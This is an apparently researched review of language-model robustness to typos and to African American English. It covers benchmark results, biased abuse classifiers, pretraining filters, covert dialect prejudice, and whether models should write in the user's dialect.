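The Wikipedia study attributes mT5's results mainly to the size of its training collection. The study's table of training data can't support this, because the figures are evidently in different units. The table lists more English text for mBERT, which was trained on Wikipedia, than for XLM-R, which was trained on 2.5 terabytes of web pages.

Pagnoni and colleagues provide better evidence in their comparison of two subword models with their byte-level one. Llama 3.1, trained on 16 times as much text as the other subword model of its size, lost 16.4 points to noise, while the other lost 22.2. The noise was heavy and included odd capitals as well as missing letters, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in ordinary typing. Still, it is the clearest sign that pretraining on more text narrows the gap.

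### Frontier models in 2026

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 alongside older and smaller models. They put a typo in 10% of words, either replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two letters. They averaged the scores over four tests: yes-or-no questions about a passage, physical common sense, choosing the continuation of a description, and school maths. The open models answered 1,000 questions per test and OpenAI's models answered 100.

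| Model | Clean | Points lost, wrong key | Relative drop | Points lost, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 9.3 | 10% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 14.7 | 16% | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 8.0 | 9% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 86.9 | 13.7 | 16% | 16.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 80.4 | 12.4 | 15% | 17.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 69.6 | 14.6 | 21% | 15.7 |
| Mistral, 7B | 58.8 | 11.2 | 19% | 12.9 |

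OpenAI's models without extended reasoning lost less than the small open models on both measures, but GPT-5.4 was no more robust than GPT-4o. Scale helped most with wrong-key typos. These lowered the maths score of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, by one point on one sample of 100 problems and by five on another. On the second sample, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters lost 18 points. Swapped letters still lowered the larger model's scores by 13 and 16 points.

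The absolute losses look too large for typos alone. With wrong keys in 30% of words, Llama 3.1 fell to 50.5% on the common-sense test, which is no better than guessing because each question has two options. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the smaller Gemma answered 62% of four-option reading questions correctly with typos in 70% of words. A model in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) scored 68.8% on MMLU, which also has four options, with typos in 75% of words. Typos in the instructions or answer labels, which Zhao and colleagues kept clean, would explain a drop as large as Llama's.

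Hu and colleagues found much milder effects. They left numbers and answer formats unchanged, and accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words contained an error. Only the least accurate tenth of Dhakal and colleagues' volunteers made more errors than that. Above that level accuracy fell, dropping by 30 to 40 points on school maths when every word had a typo. Several errors in one word did the most harm. Three edits in each of 20% of the words reduced accuracy about twice as much as one edit in each of 50%, because a word with one wrong letter is easier to infer from the surrounding sentence than a word with three.

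Some kinds of noise now barely affect performance, at least on simple tasks. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, lowercasing messages caused no measurable loss for the 28 competent models, and missing punctuation caused hardly any. Typos caused the largest loss. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered even the largest models' scores by several points, and that commercial frontier models lost about as many points as open ones.

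### Does reasoning help?

A reasoning model has a chance to notice a typo and work out the intended word before it answers. Zhu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues each ran one model with and without reasoning and came to opposite conclusions. The table shows the points lost on school maths:

| Model and typo | Problems | Lost without reasoning | Lost with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, wrong key | 100 | 4 | 9 |
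| GPT-5.4, swapped letters | 100 | 15 | 23 |
| Qwen3 8B, wrong key | 164 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, random letter | 164 | 7.3 | about 0 |

The results probably differ mainly because Hu and colleagues protected numbers and Zhu and colleagues did not. A swap that turns "15 apples" into "51 apples" changes the right answer, and reasoning can't recover the original number, nor can a spell-checker find the error. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of four open models, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when the swapped characters were in a number, compared with 33% when they weren't.

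This explains why reasoning could not help GPT-5.4 on maths, but not why it did worse with reasoning than without. Across the four tests with wrong-key typos, GPT-5.4 got a net 23 more of the 400 questions wrong when it used reasoning, and 14 of those came from the test of continuing a description. Each test had 100 questions, so some of that may be chance. Hu and colleagues' result also covers only one model and one test.

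Zhu and colleagues found further evidence that a typo's location matters more than its presence. They took maths problems padded with an irrelevant sentence and put the same amount of typo noise in either the sentence that mattered or the padding. Typos in the sentence that mattered lowered scores by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points for typos in the padding.

They also asked Llama 3.1 to correct the text before answering. On school maths problems with wrong-key typos, this recovered half the lost accuracy. On the questions about a passage, it lowered accuracy from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. Using a larger Llama to correct the text avoided this harm but helped in only one of four conditions.

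A model can also identify a typo and still answer incorrectly. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano began several answers with "Likely a typo", although the prompt asked only for a choice among the options. Its accuracy fell anyway, as did that of the other two models.

Reasoning seems more useful for dialect. OpenAI's o1 lost far less performance than GPT-4o on Lin and colleagues' AAE problems, although step-by-step prompting did not help every model. The effect of model size on dialect robustness was mixed, since how GPT-4o compared with the small Mistral depended on the measure.

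Models do get better at recognising dialects with scale. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the variety of English in Oh and colleagues' conversations about 70% of the time, and Qwen3 8B about 32%. But De Timmerman and colleagues suspect that reasoning training, which relies on maths, logic and code, pushes models towards standard English. That would explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer AAE features in its replies with reasoning than without. People in their study clearly preferred GPT-4.1 mini's replies to those of Gemini with reasoning.

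The newest model in these typo tests is GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones. The newest models in the dialect tests are from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most measurements of how size affects robustness come from open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

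## When does a robustness gap become unfair treatment?

Nearly everyone makes typos, and someone whose question fails because of one can fix it and ask again. A model that handles typos badly therefore inconveniences nearly all its users a little. Language learners and people typing on phones are affected more than others, but the burden does not fall mainly on one community.

A robustness gap becomes unfair treatment when it affects speakers of a particular dialect. Someone who writes in African American English (AAE) encounters the gap in almost every message and can avoid it only by switching to Standard American English (SAE). Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, cite research in which AAE speakers had to change how they speak so that language technology would understand them, and found this frustrating and alienating. AAE speakers also face discrimination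 over their speech in schools, housing, jobs and courts, so software errors add to an existing disadvantage.

Average scores hide a loss that falls on a small group. Suppose that 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 users write in African American English (AAE), that typos lower accuracy by 2 percentage points for every user, and that dialect lowers it by another 10 for the AAE users. Averaged over all users, the loss is 2 points from typos and half a point from dialect. A developer who looks only at the overall score will work on typos first, although the AAE users lose five times as much to dialect as to typos.

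### Worse answers and simpler explanations

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, gave seven models 2,850 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU and 1,333 logic problems, each in both SAE and AAE. A language model rewrote the questions and problems in AAE, with instructions that covered the 11 grammatical features from VALUE and left out spellings that imitate pronunciation, such as "dat". AAE speakers preferred its sentences to those of an earlier AI converter in 74% to 79% of comparisons.

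Every model scored lower in AAE on every group of subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Subject | Seven models, SAE | Seven models, AAE | GPT-4 Turbo, SAE | GPT-4 Turbo, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and maths | 64.4 | 57.1 | 82.1 | 74.5 |
| Social science | 70.5 | 59.4 | 85.3 | 71.1 |
| Humanities | 65.7 | 55.4 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| Logic | 47.0 | 43.2 | 63.8 | 62.0 |

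(Zhou and colleagues put the average relative drop in the humanities at 18.2%, but their own scores give about 15.5%.)

Some of the loss could come from the rewriting. When Zhou and colleagues converted the questions back into SAE, 93.7% still had the same meaning. If GPT-4 had got all the others wrong, its MMLU score would have fallen by about 5 points, roughly half of the 10.7 it lost.

A second experiment suggests that the model's handling of AAE matters more. Zhou and colleagues wrote a longer prompt that told GPT-4 to act as an expert teacher, gave cultural context, and asked it to recognise the dialect and explain clearly. Its MMLU score rose from 71.8 to 78.8 in AAE and from 82.5 to 83.6 in SAE. A better prompt cannot restore information that the rewriting removed, so GPT-4 was evidently failing many questions it could answer. Because the prompt did not lower the SAE score, a developer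 could use it for everyone without first guessing their dialect.

The explanations differed as well as the answers. Zhou and colleagues measured them with the Flesch Reading Ease score, in which a higher number means easier text:

$$\text{reading ease} = 206.8 - 1.015\cdot\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\cdot\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

All seven models wrote simpler explanations for AAE questions than for SAE ones, with readability scores 4.6 to 11.2 points higher. GPT-4's explanations scored 48.5 for AAE and 40.5 for SAE, a difference equivalent to sentences about eight words shorter, or one syllable fewer in every ten or eleven words. The models' explanations for AAE questions also contained more tentative words and fewer that express certainty.

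Simpler writing isn't necessarily worse, and many people would prefer it. The reading-ease formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so it can't show whether an explanation left anything out. But these users had not asked for simpler text, and they would not be told that the same question in SAE gets a more advanced explanation. The simpler style also doesn't explain the wrong answers. Prompting GPT-4 to pay attention to its reading level cut the difference in reading ease from 8.0 to 2.7, but cut the accuracy gap only from 10.7 points to 9.9.

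### Harmless tweets flagged as abuse

Social media companies use classifiers to find abusive posts. If a classifier mistakes AAE for abuse, the company may punish people who broke no rule, and they belong to a group that abuse often targets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, looked for this bias in three steps:

1. They took five collections of tweets that people had labelled for various kinds of abuse, and trained a simple word-based classifier on each.
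2. From the tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had matched with census data, they kept those of users who mostly wrote in African American-aligned language (1.1 million tweets) or white-aligned language (14.5 million).
3. They ran each classifier on 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and averaged the share that it flagged.

| Training collection | Label | African American-aligned tweets flagged (%) | White-aligned tweets flagged (%) | Ratio |
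|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, researchers' labels | Sexism | 8.3 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 2016, activists' labels | Sexism | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 2017, crowdworkers' labels | Hate speech | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 2017, crowdworkers' labels | Offensive | 17.3 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| 2017, harassment study | Harassment | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2018, crowdworkers' labels | Hate speech | 11.1 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| 2018, crowdworkers' labels | Abusive | 17.8 | 8.0 | 2.2 |

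The classifier trained on the researchers' labels showed the opposite pattern for racism, flagging 0.1% of African American-aligned tweets and 0.3% of white-aligned ones as racist.

The last column is a measure called disparate impact:

$$\text{disparate impact} = \frac{P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{AAE})}{P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{SAE})}$$

Calculating the ratio doesn't require deciding which tweets were really abusive. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) gives 0.8 to 1.2 as the range usually accepted as fair, and every ratio in the table is above it. But the ratio would also exceed 1 if one group's tweets really contained more abuse. Davidson and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no labels for these tweets and did not know their authors' race.

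Most of the flags in both groups are probably mistakes, though. The creators of the 2018 collection estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse, but the classifier flags 17.8% of one group's tweets and 8.0% of the other's, so more of the mistakes probably fall on the first group.

Davidson and colleagues also compared tweets from the two groups that contained the same word. One such word was the n-word spelled with a final "-a", which African Americans typically use innocuously. It occurred in 2.25% of African American-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets with that word, the classifier from the 2018 collection labelled 91.2% of the African American-aligned ones and 93.0% of the white-aligned ones hate speech. Among tweets containing "bitch", it labelled 7.4% of the African American-aligned ones and 2.7% of the white-aligned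 ones hate speech.

Multiplying these figures shows that the "-a" spelling alone accounts for about 1.9 of the 5 points that separate the two groups on hate speech in the 2018 collection (2.25% × 0.912 − 0.15% × 0.930). The other 3 points come from other features of the tweets. Controlling for the word makes the classifier look fairer than it is, since flagging nearly every use of an ordinary word in one community's speech is a large part of the harm.

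### Where the labels come from

Halevy and colleagues found that annotators had labelled AAE tweets toxic more often than SAE tweets in the classifiers' training data. The figures were 98% and 80% in the 2017 crowdsourced collection, and 84% and 26% in the 2018 collection. Only about 100 of the 4,878 AAE tweets in the 2017 collection were labelled harmless, so a classifier trained on it has very few examples of harmless AAE to learn from.

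One cause is that researchers found the tweets by searching for words from Hatebase, a list of hate-speech terms. Some of those words are common in AAE and far more frequent on Twitter than the others, so the search returned many AAE tweets that contained them.

Annotators are another cause. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that markers of AAE correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used collections. Models trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE. The same was true of tweets by people who identified themselves as African American, so the result doesn't depend only on software that guesses a tweet's dialect. According to Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, a classifier in that study wrongly flagged 46% of the harmless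 AAE tweets.

Sap and colleagues then told annotators that a tweet was probably in AAE, which made them significantly less likely to label it offensive. The words had not changed, so some of the original labels reflected what annotators didn't know about the writer. Some annotators may also have become reluctant to criticise a tweet once they knew its dialect, but that would not explain why AAE tweets were rated more offensive in the first place.

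*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined whether annotators' own attitudes were related to their ratings. One group of 641 Americans rated 15 posts, and a second group of 173 rated 571 posts. Both groups also answered questions about their beliefs, including a standard questionnaire on racism. People who scored higher on racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Conservative annotators in the second group rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly.

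Annotators' racist beliefs mattered much more when the posts were hostile to Black people. For those posts, the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism was −0.574, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Prejudice therefore explains a lot about which racist posts a labelled collection misses. It explains little about why harmless AAE is labelled as abuse, for which the choice of search terms and ignorance of the dialect are better explanations.

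### Teaching a classifier to ignore dialect

Relabelling tens of thousands of tweets is expensive, so Xia and colleagues tried to remove the bias during training. One network turns each tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive. A third network, called the adversary, uses the same numbers to predict whether the tweet is in AAE. Training alternates between improving the adversary and adjusting the other two networks to minimise

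$$\alpha\, L\big(C(H(x)),\,y\big) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(D(H(x)),\,0.5\big)$$

Here $H(x)$ is the list of numbers for tweet $x$, $C$ the classifier, $y$ the correct label, $D$ the adversary and $L$ the prediction error. The first term rewards correct predictions of abuse. The second is smallest when the adversary outputs 0.5, meaning it can't detect whether the tweet is in AAE. Xia and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05, so most of the weight was on hiding the dialect.

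Each cell gives a percentage before and after this training:

| Training collection | Accuracy | Harmless AAE tweets flagged as offensive, same collection | Flagged as offensive, 20,000 other AAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 81.2 → 80.3 | 20.9 → 17.7 | 16.4 → 14.3 |
| 2017, crowdworkers | 91.9 → 90.7 | 38.3 → 42.6 | 23.7 → 24.3 |

(The last column assumes that none of those 20,000 tweets was abusive, which is roughly right. Only about 2% contained any of 20 hate-speech words.)

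With the 2018 collection, the method removed about a seventh of the false positives and lowered accuracy by a point. With the 2017 collection, it also lowered accuracy by about a point but removed no false positives. The 2017 test set had only 49 harmless AAE tweets, so the rise in the false positive rate from 38.3% to 42.6% amounts to about two tweets. The larger test doesn't show an improvement either. Xia and colleagues suspect the labels are the cause, since 97% of the AAE tweets in the 2017 test set were labeled toxic. A classifier can't learn to tell a dialect from abuse if nearly all the tweets in that dialect in its training data are labeled toxic.

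Equality of opportunity, a common standard of fairness, requires the false positive rate to be the same for both groups. Xia and colleagues report this rate only for AAE tweets. It fell in the better result, but without the rate for other tweets, we can't tell how large a gap remained.

Halevy and colleagues add a second classifier, trained on African American English (AAE). It makes the final decision when their general classifier flags a tweet that a dialect detector identifies as AAE. They report much less bias and little loss of performance. However, the dialect detector's errors carry over into the decisions.

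Flagging fewer tweets overall would be simpler, but it would also let through more abuse aimed at AAE speakers. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that moderation both wrongly silences a community and fails to protect it because it judges posts by vocabulary instead of by what they do. They point to HateCheck, a 2021 set of test sentences in which the same slur appears as an attack and as a term of affection. The four systems tested correctly classified only 18% to 40% of the harmless uses of such slurs but handled ordinary swearing almost perfectly, presumably because their training data contained plenty of harmless swearing and few friendly uses of slurs.

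The rates for AAE here come from classifiers built between 2019 and 2021, which are much weaker than today's language models. Sabadin and colleagues tested two current moderation models and three other systems, but they compared languages, not dialects of English. In 51 of 55 system-language pairs, the system was worse than individual native speakers at telling harmful messages from similar harmless ones. Stronger systems did better in nine of the eleven languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi, so progress widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages.

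### Judging the writer

A model can understand a message correctly and still treat its author unfairly. Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King tested for this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024). Their method, matched guise probing, adapts an older technique in which people hear the same message in two language varieties and rate the speaker each time. In their version, a model reads text in AAE or SAE and judges the writer, and the prompt doesn't mention race.

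According to Sandoval and colleagues' summary, the models associated AAE with negative stereotypes, which affected their judgments of people's employability and criminality. Training with human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, did not remove the effect. That training probably works best on openly racist statements, which these prompts don't call for.

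This prejudice is separate from a robustness gap. A model that answered questions equally well in both dialects could still recommend a worse job for the AAE speaker, and an accuracy test would not detect this. The consequences are most serious where software screens job applications or assesses people for courts, since the result can depend on race without anyone mentioning it.

### Text that never reaches the model

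Developers filter web text before pretraining because much of it is boilerplate, spam or pornography. For GPT-3, its 2020 model, OpenAI used a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

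Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas got higher quality scores. With the other factors held constant, a school in a fully rural county scored about 7 points out of 100 below one in a fully urban county, and schools scored 1 point higher where local house prices were twice as high. These effects are modest, and the factors together explain 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered more, with opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than pieces about food.

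The scores did not measure quality in any ordinary sense. News from unreliable sources scored as high as news from reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama scored lower than non-fiction.

Gururangan and colleagues measured the effect of place and wealth, while Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked at AAE itself in *Data Caricatures*. They searched 12 open pretraining collections with a dialect classifier and found AAE in 0.0009% to 0.18% of documents, depending on the collection. The share was lowest in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text.

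Comparing the web collection C4 with and without its block list shows the effect of that filter alone, which removes every page that contains a listed word. The filter cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but cut the documents classified as AAE from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer automatic filters, which score web pages for language, toxicity or quality, on 235,490 AAE documents and the same number in the English of white Americans, all from a large web collection. Thirteen of the 16 gave AAE documents lower average scores, which makes the filters more likely to remove them. Two of the three exceptions were trained partly on Wikipedia as an example of good text, so using formal text as a reference doesn't always bias a filter against AAE.

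These documents were not matched pairs, and the AAE ones were about a third shorter, which could affect some filters. The dialect classifier also made many mistakes. When three AAE speakers checked a sample from C4, they found AAE features in only 23% of the documents the classifier had labeled with the most confidence, compared with 45% of those it had labeled with the least. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of what the filters remove is therefore not AAE, and the true share of AAE in these collections may be even smaller than it looks.

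Filtering could plausibly make models less accurate on AAE, but neither study tested this, because neither trained a model on the filtered text. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that heavy use of GPT-3's filter lowered scores on various tasks, but that finding isn't specific to dialects. A direct test would be to pretrain two models that differ only in the filter and give both the same questions in AAE and SAE.

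Removing the filters might not help much. Even without its block list, only 0.11% of C4's documents contain AAE, while about a tenth of Americans speak it, according to a 1997 estimate. Deas and colleagues think the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, since transcripts of natural AAE conversation are rare online.

Adding more AAE from the same sources could even do harm. Of the texts in filtered C4 that contained AAE features, the AAE speakers thought 51% were probably not written by native speakers. Some were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect. At least 12% of the AAE documents in filtered C4 overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics, which differ from how people usually write to a chatbot.

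### Should researchers call a dialect noise?

Most tests of dialect robustness start with questions in Standard American English (SAE). Researchers rewrite them in African American English (AAE) and count a changed answer as a failure. Critics object that this makes SAE the norm and AAE a deviation from it. The SAE sentence "he usually works" means about the same as the AAE sentence "he be working", but people don't usually describe the SAE sentence as a damaged version of the AAE one. Linguists call unspoken beliefs about which ways of speaking are correct "language ideology", and Gururangan and colleagues apply the term to treating internet language as noisy English.

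Requiring the same answer can also be the wrong standard. "He be working" means that he works regularly, so a test that treated it as equivalent to "he is working" would reward a model for ignoring the "be". In moderation, dialect can be relevant evidence. The same word may be friendly between two Black users and hostile from a white user to a Black one, so a system that gave both messages the same label would be wrong about one of them.

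Defenders reply that only paired questions hold difficulty constant. Davidson and colleagues' ratios don't come from paired texts, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the tweets' content. Pairing also doesn't require treating SAE as the norm, because the gap in points between two versions is the same size whichever one comes first. The relative drop does use SAE as the baseline, because it divides by the SAE score. GPT-4's social science score was 16.6% lower in AAE than in SAE, which is the same as 20% higher in SAE than in AAE.

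The defence of pairing is sound, but it addresses only part of the objection. Pairs built from SAE benchmarks test only the questions in those benchmarks. Researchers could also start from questions written by AAE speakers and have them rewritten in SAE, as Deas, Grieser and colleagues did with their translation texts in 2023. That would keep the difficulty constant and let AAE speakers choose some of the content. Researchers could also drop the word "noise" without changing any measurements.

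### Should a model answer in the user's dialect?

A model that understands AAE doesn't have to write it. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which variety they would want a model to use in seven situations, such as personal and professional assistants, customer service, email and text messages. The options were always SAE, always AAE, automatic matching of the user's language, a user-controlled switch, and no preference. Most people chose SAE or the switch. They preferred SAE for email and were more open to automatic matching in text messages.

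Another 228 Black Americans rated how well GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral write AAE. Each model received a few real examples and continued an interview or a tweet, and the raters didn't know whether a person or a model had written the continuation. They rated statements about it from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Source text | People | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
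|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains AAE features | Interviews | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Contains AAE features | Tweets | −0.57 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Mocks how some Black people speak | Interviews | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |
| Mocks how some Black people speak | Tweets | −0.79 | −0.57 | 0.14 | −0.20 |

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models write AAE about as authentically as people do. The ratings could also mean that the models exaggerate the dialect. Raters found more AAE in the models' text than in text written by people, and Llama's tweets were the only ones they tended to find mocking.

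Counts of grammatical features support the second reading. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* compared 110,000 real tweets with tweets that models had written when asked for AAE. Llama used "ain't" about 881 times per 10,000 sentences and people about 242 times. GPT-4o mini used habitual "be" twice as often as people did (88 against 44). In imitated interviews, by contrast, all three models used too little of it. The models had learned some conspicuous marks of AAE without learning how often people use them, and perhaps raters notice such marks more when a text overuses them. (The two studies used different sizes of Llama and different prompts, so the comparison is loose.)

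The imitated interviews also contained stereotypes. The prompt asked the model to play an African American from a particular city talking about their life. Many of the stories described single-parent homes, drug dealers on the corner, and escape through basketball or the army. The tone was often cheerful, and GPT-4o mini's sentences were on average about twice as positive as those of real speakers. Because the prompt named the speaker's race, the stories are evidence of stereotypes about African Americans, but they don't show that a message in AAE would trigger them.

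Automatic matching is also risky because a system has to classify the user as an AAE speaker before replying in AAE, which comes close to guessing the user's race. Hofmann and colleagues' results suggest that such a guess can influence other judgments. A switch lets users choose for themselves, so the system doesn't have to guess.
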